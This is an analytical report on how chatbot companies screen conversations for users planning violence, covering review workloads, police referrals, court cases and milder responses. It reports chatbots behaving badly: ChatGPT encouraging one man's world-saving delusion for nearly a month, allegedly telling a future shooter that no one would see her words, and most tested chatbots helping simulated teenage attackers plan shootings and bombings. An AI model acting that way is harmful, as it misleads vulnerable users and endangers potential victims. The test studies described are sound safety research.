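In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words from one man's conversations with ChatGPT. For nearly a month, the chatbot had encouraged his belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. The case involved delusion, not violence, but a detector for violence could count flags in the same way, so that a reviewer who might reasonably dismiss one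 ambiguous message would look more closely after thirty.

Counting flags can mislead, because harmless people repeat themselves too. A novelist may spend a year writing about the same murder, and a system that mistakenly treats thirty flags from one manuscript as thirty independent pieces of evidence will rank the novelist among the most dangerous users on the service. Change over time is usually more informative than repetition, for example when someone moves from writing about violence in general to writing about violence at his own workplace, or adds a date to a violent fantasy.

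At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 67 hours to read a million words. In practice, software has to select or summarise the history for the reviewer, who then depends on the tool whose output he is supposed to check. If the summary leaves out the manuscript, the reviewer will make the same mistake as the software.

Newer models should reduce this problem. A language model can read a full history in a few minutes, and the models Berlin and Swanda tested applied long rules more consistently than people did. Several stronger models have come out since. In the worked example, a company could have one of them reread all 900,000 flagged histories before any employee saw them, which might greatly reduce false alarms. But the log would not show whether a user really has the gun he mentions.

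### Too few attackers' logs to test on

To find out whether a detector catches 90% of planners, a company needs conversations by people known to have been planning violence. The five public attacks linked to chatbots are far too few, because a detector that flagged all five could still have a true catch rate of only about 50%. Measuring a 90% rate to within five percentage points would take about 140 such logs.

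Few chatbot logs from attackers exist because attacks are rare, and police, prosecutors and companies keep many of those logs confidential. It's unclear whether logs from people whose plans were thwarted should count, since nobody can be sure they would have gone ahead.

False alarms are much easier to measure than missed planners. Nearly all users are harmless, so a company can run its software on a million users chosen at random and treat almost every flag as a mistake. It could therefore know its false-alarm rate quite precisely but have very little idea how many planners it misses. A company under pressure to show progress would be tempted to report only the false-alarm rate.

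Simulated conversations can partly fill the gap, as they did in the Verily test, but they contain what their writers expect a dangerous person to write. Even a few real attackers' logs might show which of those expectations are wrong. Training a detector on those few logs is riskier, because it might learn to recognise those particular attackers instead of people like them.

Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, along with borderline cases in which the user's behaviour was worrying but nothing bad followed. For violence, the borderline cases may be more useful, because they are the harmless conversations that look most like plans, and a detector and its reviewers have to learn to set those aside. OpenAI already has hundreds of possible cases among the accounts it banned without calling the police, but it would need to find out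 what their owners did afterwards.

### Who reads the flags

OpenAI has not published how many reviewers it has. Its August 2025 notice described them as "a small team trained on our usage policies" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). Training on usage policies does not teach reviewers to assess threats, which may be why OpenAI later brought in behavioural experts.

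During the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, said that about 200 people worked on safety at the company. The live blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* lists the groups he described, which handled investigations but also trained models, tested them for dangerous abilities and wrote the rules for their behaviour. Unless OpenAI also uses outside contractors, the number of people reading flagged conversations must be well below 200.

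The people who do read chat logs also look for problems other than violence. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes OpenAI's investigations team in early 2025 as focused on problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company must already have been screening for violence to some extent, because its software flagged Van Rootselaar's account that June.

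Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that has to search millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. A backlog matters more for violence than for fraud. If reviewers read a conversation three weeks after the software flagged it, the attack it clearly warned about may already have happened.

In the worked example, reading 900,000 flagged conversations at ten minutes each would take about 150,000 hours, or a year's work for some 94 people. Investigating the remaining 9,648 cases for four hours each would occupy another 24 people. A company of OpenAI's size could afford this, but those 118 people would be a large part of a safety staff of 200. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of users instead of 0.1%, the first reading alone would require more than 900 people.

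Hard cases can take much longer than four hours. About a dozen employees discussed the Tumbler Ridge account, according to The Decoder's summary. If a dozen people spent two hours each on every case that reached investigation, that would take about 230,000 hours a year, the work of 145 full-time staff. They might still disagree. When OpenAI asked physicians and psychologists to judge whether ChatGPT's replies to distressed users were desirable, the experts disagreed as much as 29% of the time, Platformer reported. Judging how dangerous a user is, which these experts were not asked to do, is hardly easier.

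A company with too few reviewers has to make its screening software less sensitive or leave some flags unread. OpenAI says that reviewers can dismiss a case or "deprioritize" it as low-risk, which is sensible if someone eventually reads the low-priority cases. But when there are too few reviewers, the number of planners a company misses depends partly on its hiring, and it could miss more each year simply because its user numbers grew faster than its staff.

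### When a weak screen is still worth running

Supporters of screening can accept these numbers and still defend it. A flag that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 may justify spending ten minutes reading the conversation, though it would be a terrible reason to send the police. Blood banks similarly test every donation for rare infections with a cheap, sensitive test, accept that many positive results will be false, and use a more exact test to find the real ones.

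The cost of screening is easy to justify. Suppose each first reading costs $10 and each investigation $400, so that the process in the worked example costs about $13 million a year, or $25,000 for each planner referred. If one in ten of those planners would otherwise have killed someone, and the police stop half of them, the company saves about 26 lives at $500,000 each. If only one user in ten million were a planner, each life saved would cost about $5 million. American government agencies routinely accept safety rules that cost more than twice as much per life saved.

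These figures leave out the harm to users. About 900,000 harmless people have a stranger read something they thought was private, though most will never know. The police get involved with 450 of them. A company can reduce the loss of privacy by letting a model do more of the reading and by showing staff only the relevant part of a conversation. It can involve the police with fewer harmless people only by being more certain before it refers anyone, which usually means missing more planners.

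The comparison with blood banks is also limited because their second test measures something different from the first, while a reviewer rereads the same messages that triggered the flag. The police could check independently, but the company would have to tell them whom it suspects.

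## What happens after the police are told

A police officer can visit a user, look for a gun and talk to the person the user wrote about. Nobody has measured how often such visits prevent violence. The little evidence available comes from company totals, a few referrals whose outcomes are partly public, and cases where the police got a similar warning from someone other than an AI company.

### What the totals count

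OpenAI published its figure of more than 200 referrals on 30 October 2026, in a post that its *Safety* page lists as *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. The company wrote that these referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo pointed out that OpenAI gave no total for any earlier quarter. OpenAI also didn't explain whether someone it reports to both the FBI and a local force counts once or twice.

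The two cases it linked to as evidence fall outside that quarter. Police arrested the Florida man in May and the Brazilian man in June, so OpenAI must have reported both before July.

A referral total measures how often OpenAI's staff thought someone was dangerous enough to report, while the number of government requests depends on whom the police suspect and of what. Police also request chat logs when investigating crimes that put nobody's life at risk. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. It disclosed data in response to only one of ten emergency requests. It does not say why it disclosed nothing in the other nine cases, but some may have concerned people who had no account.

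The number of child abuse reports mostly depends on how many files are reported. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports about 126,226 pieces of content, and one user who uploaded a large collection could account for hundreds. The total also includes supplemental reports, which add to earlier ones. OpenAI files roughly 300 child abuse reports for every referral over violence, but this does not mean that 300 times as many users are abusing children as planning attacks.

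These totals don't show what the police found. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, and the first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. It is supposed to address "the effectiveness of our safeguards" and include anonymised examples, but Rijo noted that the company had not committed to any particular statistics. The most useful statistic would be a count of what officers found after each referral, such as a weapon, a frightened victim, a man writing a novel, or nobody at the address. OpenAI may not have this information, because the police don't have to tell a company what came of its tip.

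In March 2026 the Canadian government asked OpenAI to review messages that the company had flagged in the past but not reported, which could have filled part of the gap. Neither side appears to have published findings or confirmed that the review is complete. That is a pity, because old flags are unusually informative. The police could check which of the people who wrote the messages have since been violent, as some may have been, though probably not most. If OpenAI's current rate of about 800 referrals a year applied to the backlog, and 3% of the users were Canadian, a year's worth would be about two dozen people, few enough for the RCMP to look up individually.

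### Four people the companies reported

The press has described four referrals in some detail. OpenAI made the first two in the table and Anthropic made the others.

| Person reported | What he or she wrote | What police found | Result | Was violence averted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in Florida, by May 2026 | Repeated threats to kill a former girlfriend | She was already receiving anonymous threats, which they linked to him | Guilty plea, eight years' probation | Stalking interrupted; a killing, unknown |
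| Man in Brazil, by June 2026 | Allegedly, plans to kill his son and attack police | Little is public | 54 days in custody, then an electronic tag; denies guilt | Unknown |
| Man in San Francisco, August 2026 | Allegedly, a threat to Anthropic's chief executive that mentioned a gun | Nothing that led to a charge | Not detained | Probably a false alarm |
| Woman in Florida, September 2026 | Allegedly, threats to attack a sheriff's office | She said she used Claude as a diary | Felony charge | Unknown |

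The Florida man's case is the best documented. In March he began writing to ChatGPT about the end of a six-month relationship, and he soon threatened to kill the woman and then himself. OpenAI sent the FBI an emergency warning, according to the arrest warrant quoted in CNN Chile's *Estados Unidos*. In May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that a deputy who read them saw repeated rehearsal and planning, though a lawyer might have considered them venting. It adds that the file did not include ChatGPT's replies.

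Deputies then went to check that the woman was safe. She had been getting threatening messages from numbers generated by an app, and she had kept screenshots. Lopez (2026), in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT*, reported that she had not gone to the police, partly because she still had feelings for the man and hoped he would stop. Detectives matched the messages to the log. They might never have heard from her without the referral, and their case would have been much weaker if she had not kept the screenshots.

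In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats and misusing a communications device. The charges carried up to 25 years in prison, but under a deal the woman approved, he got probation and no formal conviction. He must wear an ankle monitor for two years, attend a programme for abusers, and stay away from the woman and from weapons.

The referral interrupted a crime that was already happening, which is a benefit even if he never meant to kill anyone. It is much less certain that the referral prevented a murder. His lawyer said he owned no guns. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that in March he threatened to kill her by the end of the month. If that is right, his deadline had passed weeks before deputies heard of the threat. Lopez also reported that he left jail after two days on a $100,000 bond, although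 CNN Chile, using a Spanish news agency's report, wrote that he had been in custody since May. If he was free for those three months and left her alone, the arrest may have scared him off, or he may never have intended to carry out the threat.

The San Francisco case looks like a mistake, though the police can also decline to charge a guilty person if they lack evidence. Anthropic's staff had a conflict of interest, because they were judging a threat against their own chief executive. That gave them more reason than usual to call the police, and they might not have done the same for a stranger threatened in the same words. Nobody outside the company can check whether the conflict affected their decision.

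Just after five in the morning on 26 September, the Florida woman allegedly wrote to Claude that she was about to attack the sheriff's office. About 20 hours later she wrote that this was the last chance and that she had got a new gun that day, according to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026). Deputies arrested her at home without incident before the end of the month, so this referral took days, while the Florida man's may have taken weeks.

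Her two messages could support opposite conclusions. The attack she had announced for that moment did not happen, which suggests that she was only venting. But a named target and a newly bought gun are what a threat assessor would worry about most. The published accounts do not make clear whether deputies found the gun, which would be the most useful fact for deciding which conclusion is right. They rely largely on the arrest report, and Anthropic had not confirmed the case, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) cites a count by the technology site Tom's Hardware, in which hers was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August.

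The police had an independent way to check what the user had written only in the Florida man's case, because he had threatened a particular person, who could tell them what else he had done. When someone threatens an office building, or people in general, the police may have nobody to ask. Referrals are therefore likely to be most useful in cases of stalking and domestic violence, even though school shootings dominate the debate about referrals.

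### When the message is the only crime

Police who act early often find little to charge. A person who plans a murder alone generally commits no crime until they take a substantial step towards it. Conspiracy requires an agreement with another person, so planning with a chatbot does not qualify. If officers find no weapon or preparations, prosecutors who want a conviction have to argue that the messages themselves were a criminal threat.

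Messages meant only for a chatbot may fall outside some threat laws, but Florida's statute is unusually broad. It covers a written threat to kill someone or carry out a mass shooting if the writer sends it "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". Prosecutors can argue that the woman's messages qualify because Anthropic's employees could view them and did. The statute doesn't require the sheriff's office to have received them.

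That argument could also make it a felony to save a private diary online, because employees of a cloud storage company may be able to open a customer's files in some circumstances. A court could avoid this result by deciding that a person "sends" a threat only when they intend someone to read it.

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the US Constitution also requires the state to show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. A woman who believed she was writing a diary can say that she never thought about how others would take it. This defence will get weaker as more people learn, for example from well-publicised arrests, that companies read flagged chats.

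The Florida man's guilty plea doesn't settle any of this, because he had also sent threats to the woman herself. If the Florida woman's case goes to trial, it could be a much better test.

The police can sometimes make a person less dangerous without a conviction. Since 2018, police in Florida have been able to ask a judge for a risk protection order. If the judge finds clear and convincing evidence of danger, the order can take away the person's guns for up to a year, and it doesn't create a criminal record. This seems a better fit for someone who has only written alarming things to a chatbot than a charge that carries up to 15 years in prison. Cheon and colleagues want a court to review a referred chat before prosecutors use it. The order achieves some of what they want from that review, because a judge considers the danger separately from any punishment.

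### Police who had a warning and could not stop the attack

Long before chatbots, the police received tips about people who later carried out school shootings. In January 2018 a caller told the FBI's tip line that a young man in Florida had guns, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. Staff did not pass the tip to the FBI's Miami office. About six weeks later the man killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland. The FBI admitted it had not followed its procedures.

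A case in Georgia is more worrying because the police did most of what could be expected of them. In May 2023 the FBI received anonymous tips about online threats to shoot up a school at an unspecified place and date. The FBI traced the threats to Georgia within a day and told the local sheriff. Deputies interviewed a 13-year-old boy, who denied writing the threats, and his father, who said the boy had no unsupervised access to the hunting guns in the house. The deputies alerted local schools but had no grounds for an arrest. Sixteen months later a gunman killed four people at Apalachee High School, and prosecutors charged the same boy with the murders.

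The tip line failed in Florida. In Georgia, the tip quickly reached the right officers, but they had only one conversation with the boy, who denied everything, and no power to keep watching him. A chatbot referral would have been more useful to them than an anonymous tip, since a company can usually connect the messages to an account and supply months of context, but it would not have given them a reason to come back a year later.

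Research on gun removal is more encouraging. In 2019, Garen Wintemute and colleagues described 21 cases in which California judges had ordered people who had threatened a mass shooting, or seemed likely to commit one, to give up their guns. None of the threatened shootings had happened. The researchers acknowledged that some of these people would never have attacked anyone, so the result cannot show how many shootings the orders prevented.

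The evidence is better for suicide, which is common enough for researchers to estimate how many deaths a law prevents. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that Connecticut's gun removal law had prevented one suicide for every 10 to 20 people whose guns the police took. Since many attackers are suicidal, a referral that leads to a gun removal could save a life even if the reviewers were wrong to expect an attack.

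OpenAI could learn more about its referrals by comparing people just above its threshold with people just below it. The two groups would have written similar things, but the police would have heard about only the first. If each group had 400 people, 5% of those below the threshold went on to commit serious violence, and a police visit halved the risk, court records would show about 20 violent people in the unreported group and ten in the reported group. A gap of that size in one year could still be chance, but the same gap two years running would be fairly convincing. Someone would have to follow up people whom the company had decided not to report and accept that a few of them might hurt somebody in the meantime, a risk OpenAI already takes without learning from it.

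### What a reporting duty does to the police

Police can act on a referral only if an officer has time to read it. The number of reports can grow quickly when the law requires companies to make them, as it does for child sexual abuse material in the United States. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received about 1.1 million reports in 2014 and 36.2 million in 2023. The total fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because the center had begun letting companies combine reports about the same viral file.

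In 2023 the center marked only about 64,000 of these reports, or one in every 570, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. A 2024 study by Grossman and colleagues found that many reports were of poor quality. Officers told the researchers that they often couldn't tell which of two similar reports would lead to someone who was abusing a child. One might be about a teenager who had shared a shocking meme, and the other about a man with a victim in the next room. Companies often left out information that would have helped officers distinguish between them.

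The study also noted that some American courts require the police to get a warrant before viewing a reported image if software found it and no employee opened it before the company reported it. Fully automated reporting saves the company money but can add hours to officers' work. The same could happen with chats that a classifier sends straight to the police, which is a practical reason for human review, in addition to fairness to the user.

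The volume of reports depends partly on how much each company searches, which is voluntary. In 2023 Meta's services made more than 30 million of the reports, while Apple, which searched far less, made 267 under the same legal duty. A duty to report violence could have similarly uneven results, with one company sending a great many reports and another with just as many dangerous users sending hardly any.

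Congress extended the reporting duty in May 2024 to the online enticement of children, which means communicating with a child in order to commit a sexual offence. Detecting enticement is more like detecting planned violence than image matching is, because someone has to judge intent from a conversation. The center received about 187,000 enticement reports in 2023 and more than 546,000 in 2024. The law doesn't explain the whole increase, because the number had already more than doubled in 2023. But companies that knowingly fail to report now face larger fines, up to $850,000 for a first offence by the biggest services, and they face no fine for reporting too much.

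AI companies have already filed large numbers of reports that were nearly useless. The center received more than a million reports connected with generative AI in 2025. Most came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it had collected to train its models. The center said the police could do nothing with these reports because Amazon did not supply the details needed to trace the images.

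A duty to report violence would produce far fewer than 36 million reports, because there is no database of known threats for software to match messages against. But a much smaller number could still overwhelm the police, who have to do more than open a file on a possible murderer. In the worked example of a chatbot with 900 million users, the company referred 968 people a year. If fear of penalties led it to skip the last investigation and report everyone its reviewers had sent for investigation, the police would get 9,648 cases, 93% of them about harmless people. At 20 hours each, the cases would take about 193,000 hours to check, or a full year's work for some 120 officers. The police would find another 130 people planning violence, provided they took every report equally seriously.

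### If OpenAI had called the police in June 2025

British Columbia claims that one phone call could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. That claim can be tested against what the police knew and what the law allowed them to do.

The RCMP already knew Van Rootselaar. An officer who looked up her name would probably have found the fire in 2023 and the guns that police had once taken from the house. The messages would have added that she was thinking about killing other people, so the RCMP would be unlikely to have dismissed her as another angry young person online.

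A criminal charge would have been difficult. Canada's offence of uttering threats does not require the threat to reach its target, but prosecutors must prove that the speaker meant it to intimidate someone or to be taken seriously. ChatGPT had allegedly assured the user that no one would know what she said, so she could have argued that she meant neither.

The police had other powers with lower requirements. If they had reasonable grounds to believe that it was unsafe for her to have guns, they could have asked a judge for a warrant to search for and seize them. A judge could then have banned her from possessing weapons for up to five years. Under British Columbia's mental health law, officers can take a person to a doctor if she seems to have a mental disorder and is acting in a way likely to endanger herself or others. With the attorney general's consent, the police could also have sought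 a peace bond, a court order that imposes conditions on a person when there are reasonable grounds to fear that she is about to commit serious violence. A peace bond does not require an identified victim. It can last a year, so a one-year order made in the summer of 2025 would still have been in force in February.

Each of these has an obvious weakness in this case. A hospital stay might have lasted only a few weeks. If the police still had the household's guns in June 2025, as the press reports that Hannaford cites suggest, officers who searched might have found none and left reassured. A record of the messages would have been a strong reason not to return those guns, but according to the authorities she used different ones in the attack. A weapons ban would have made it illegal for her to have those too, but this would have helped only if somebody had found them or if the ban had discouraged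 whoever supplied them.

Eight months' notice would have helped most by giving the police more than one chance to intervene. They could have visited again, spoken to her doctors and asked her family about guns outside the house. OpenAI would have had a reason to watch for her return, and if its staff had found the second account, they could have sent the RCMP the question she allegedly asked in August about being idolised as a mass shooter. Investigators who examined her devices might have found the man whom US prosecutors accuse of conspiring with her, if the two were already in touch. But all of this requires the police to keep following up for eight months on someone who has not committed a crime, and the deputies in Georgia had neither the grounds nor the staff to do that.

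As a rough calculation, if there was an 80% chance that the RCMP would have followed up the tip properly, a 50% chance that they would then have concluded she was dangerous, and a 30% chance that whatever they did next would still have been effective in February, the call would have had about a 12% chance of preventing the attack. Eight people died, so a phone call and some police work would have saved roughly one life on average.

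By that measure OpenAI should have called. The families suing the company have to meet a higher standard and prove that a report would *probably* have prevented their injuries. For the combined chance to exceed one half, each of the three steps would need a chance of about 80%.

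## What companies can do without calling the police

Before calling the police, a company can have its chatbot refuse to help or end the conversation, and it can close the account or alert someone the user knows. Companies take these steps on weaker evidence than they require for a police referral, so they are more often wrong about the user, but their mistakes do less harm. A novelist whose chatbot won't discuss a murder weapon loses some time, while one visited by two armed officers may stay frightened long after they leave.

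Milder steps also reach people whom the company never reports. In the worked example of a chatbot with 900 million users, the software flagged 292 planners whom staff did not refer. If one in ten of them would have killed someone, and milder steps dissuaded 10% of those who would have, the company would prevent about three killings a year this way, compared with about 26 through referrals.

### Refusing and discouraging

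A chatbot can refuse to give practical help with an attack, and it can also try to talk the user out of it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test whether chatbots do either, and published the results as *Killer Apps* in March 2026. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios on ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. Testers presented themselves as people planning an attack and then asked about targets and weapons, according to the center's summary, copied in Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*.

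Eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of the tests, according to slides from Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union programme. The technology site AI Productivity reports that Perplexity helped in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude refused in 68% and discouraged violence in 76%. Claude therefore sometimes argued against an attack without directly refusing. The site also reports that only 18.9% of the 720 responses were direct refusals, and that Character.AI encouraged violence in seven responses.

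Gizmodo thought the findings looked limited in scope and statistical rigour. But with 72 responses per chatbot, Claude's refusal rate could be off by about 11 percentage points either way, far less than the gap between its rate and Perplexity's.

The test's design is a bigger limitation. Every scripted user was dangerous, so a chatbot that refused to discuss anything would have scored perfectly, and the test didn't measure how often cautious chatbots turn away crime writers. The testers also revealed their purpose, which a real attacker could leave out to get an answer. Nor can a script show what a person does after a refusal, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter carried out her attack despite many refusals.

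Companies have replaced most of the models in that test. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested later ones, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 589 excerpts from the real conversations of 18 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Each model received a conversation up to one of the user's messages, and another model judged its reply. In the original conversations, most of them with GPT-4o, the chatbot discouraged violence or self-harm in 25.0% of the replies scored on that measure. GPT-5.4 did so in 63.2%.

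GPT-5.4 also helped with harm in fewer than 1% of replies, compared with 11.7% in the original conversations. Part of that gap is because the researchers had picked conversations that went badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, it helped in only 6.7% of replies. Not all of the other companies' models improved as much, and one version of Grok 4.20 helped in 11.6% of replies.

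GPT-5.4 discouraged violence less often when the researchers included more of the earlier conversation. After they allowed for what the chatbot had already said, an extra 100 messages lowered its rate of discouraging harm of either kind by about four percentage points. An attacker's log can run to thousands of messages, so a model that does well in a short test may do much worse with a real attacker. But these users were delusional and were not known to be planning attacks. The researchers also scored each reply separately and never continued the conversation, so they could not see whether a better answer would have calmed anyone.

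### Limiting answers and ending chats

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to spot warning signs.

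This limit applies whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so OpenAI doesn't have to guess who is dangerous or put anyone under suspicion. It slightly inconveniences students, journalists and historians, and its benefit may also be small because the same details are available elsewhere online. But a chatbot, unlike an encyclopedia, can keep answering a lonely person's questions about which killer did the most damage. Some attackers want to outdo earlier ones, so it is sensible to cut those comparisons.

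Two other limits depend on who is asking. ChatGPT will be more careful with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems even without such signs. OpenAI can apply the second limit without judging intent, but it has to know the user's age. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) found that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version over many days, even after testers told the chatbot they were 13. A teenager who lies about his age may therefore avoid the stricter limit.

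ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company has not defined the warning signs or said how many chats it has ended.

Ending a chat may help. If long conversations make a model less likely to discourage violence, starting a new one should restore some of its caution, provided the chatbot doesn't carry over its memory of the old one. The interruption may also give an angry person time to calm down. But it can cut someone off while the chatbot is urging them to get help, as OpenAI says ChatGPT often urged the Tumbler Ridge shooter to do. The crisis-service rule in Canada's Bill C-34 would reduce this risk.

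OpenAI already does something similar with users who look for child sexual abuse material. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced warnings that interrupt these users and point them to help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT explains the consequences, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

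Similar warnings have had some success elsewhere. From 2022, British users who searched for child abuse material on the pornography site Pornhub saw a warning and a simple chatbot that offered help. Researchers at the University of Tasmania reported in 2024 that such searches fell and that most people who saw one warning did not search that way again in the same session. The site displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times, but only about 490 people clicked through to the helpline's website. A warning about violence might have a weaker effect, because a man's hatred of his former wife, for example, would continue after the chat ended.

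### Banning the account

A ban cuts off the user's access to the chatbot entirely. OpenAI wrote in its April notice that it may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones, and that bans make clear to users that their behavior was unacceptable. Someone who has spent months going over a grievance with a chatbot might be better off without it. A user banned by mistake loses saved work and has to appeal, which is inconvenient but rarely does serious harm.

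OpenAI has published nothing on what banned users do next. Some probably give up, while others open a new account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, or go to a competitor. The person is then no less dangerous, and the company has lost track of someone it had reason to worry about.

OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme that technology companies use to share warning signs of possible child abuse by their users. A similar programme for violence could help one company recognise a user whom another had banned. It would also spread mistakes, so a writer whose short story one company misread as a threat could be banned from every major chatbot.

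Another option is to leave the account open, restrict what the chatbot will answer and have a reviewer check it regularly. The company would see whether the user bought a gun or calmed down. But few companies would choose to secretly watch someone they considered dangerous, because if he then killed somebody, their lawyers would have to explain why they had only watched. A more modest rule would be that, before banning anyone for violence, the company decides whether to refer him to the police. A banned user would know that the company had noticed him, and he might hide his preparations before the police arrived.

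### Telling a parent or a friend

A company can alert a parent, who can lock up a gun or take a child to a doctor without proving that a crime is coming. However, existing alerts were designed mostly to flag suicide risk, and only some cover danger to other people.

| Measure in ChatGPT | Who can get it | What sets it off | Does it cover harm to others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress alert | Parents with a linked account | Signs of acute distress, such as suicidal thoughts | No |
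| Deactivation alert | Parents with a linked account | OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence | Yes, but only afterwards |
| Pause alert (planned) | Parents with a linked account | OpenAI pauses the account for repeated talk of violence | Yes |
| Trusted Contact | An adult whom an adult user has chosen | Signs of serious self-harm | No |
| Crisis resources | Any user | Signs of distress or self-harm | No |

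The distress alerts did badly in tests. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent got an alert. Only accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics triggered alerts. In another part of the assessment, 450 prompts produced two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of those prompts called for a crisis resource.

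OpenAI objected that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched, and that linking two accounts can take several hours. The institute replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours. A message can justify giving a teenager a helpline number without justifying an alert to his parents, but that doesn't explain why an hour of talk about suicide led to no alert. In a second test, described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), parents also heard nothing in almost all cases where a simulated child was in crisis.

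Neither test covered threats to other people, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how well the violence alerts work. If those alerts also depend on weeks of chat history, they will come too late when a teenager says nothing alarming until the day of an attack.

When the danger is to others, alerting a user's family can be risky because the relative who receives the alert may be the person the user wants to hurt. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed her mother and half-brother before she went to the school. A teenager with a violent father may also be in danger if the father learns what the teenager has been typing. A reviewer who can see only the chats will often not know whether either risk is present.

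In May, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the launch of the alert for adults that the company had promised in April. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (2026) reports that the person the user picks has a week to accept the invitation. Because the user has agreed in advance, an alert is a much smaller breach of confidence than a referral to the police. OpenAI could let users extend the alerts to violence, and someone frightened by his own temper might well opt in. Most people planning an attack would not, and a man who threatens his wife may have named her as his contact years earlier, in which case the alert would go to her.

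Crisis services have a similar gap. Suicide lines are well known, but there are fewer services for people who are afraid they will hurt someone else. One is Britain's Respect Phoneline, which counsels people worried about their own abusive behaviour towards a partner. If C-34 passes, chatbots in Canada will have to refer people who threaten to kill someone to services whose staff may be trained mainly for suicidal callers.

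### Threat assessment teams

A behavioural threat assessment team works for weeks or months with someone whose behaviour causes concern. Many schools, universities and large employers have one, usually made up of managers, mental-health professionals and police or security staff. The team first talks to the person and to people who know him to find out whether he has a grievance, sees violence as the answer to it and has begun to prepare. It then agrees on a plan, which might include counselling, a change of class or shift, a relative's promise to remove the guns from the house, and a warning to anyone at risk. The team regularly checks whether the plan is working and changes it if his job, marriage or health gets worse.

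Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia developed the best-studied version, which is for schools. Its teams separate passing threats, such as an angry remark that a student takes back, from serious ones that need a plan. In a trial published in 2012, the researchers randomly chose which of 40 schools would start using the method first, and compared what happened to 201 students who had made threats. Those in schools using it were more likely to get counselling and less likely to get a long suspension.

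A 2018 study of 1,865 cases in 785 Virginia schools found that the odds of a student trying to carry out a threat were about 12 times as high when the team had judged it serious. The teams could tell more dangerous students from less dangerous ones, and the figure probably understates how well, because they intervened most with the students who worried them. Neither study could show whether the method prevents shootings, because shootings are too rare in any one group of schools.

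Adults who belong to no school or large workplace are harder to help. In Britain, police officers and mental-health nurses have worked together since 2006 in the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, which deals with people obsessed with politicians or the royal family. Among its first 100 cases of moderate or high concern, 86 people had a psychotic illness, and local services admitted 57 to hospital. A 2016 study of 100 people found a drop in worrying behaviour and police contacts from the year before the centre intervened to the year after. The study had no control group, and people tend to come to such a centre's attention at their worst moment, so some would have improved anyway.

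These results suggest that a chatbot company should prefer a team to an ordinary patrol when it can find a team. A team could have connected the Tumbler Ridge messages with the fire and the hospital stays. It would also have had a reason to come back in the autumn, whereas the deputies in Georgia visited a boy once and had no grounds to return.

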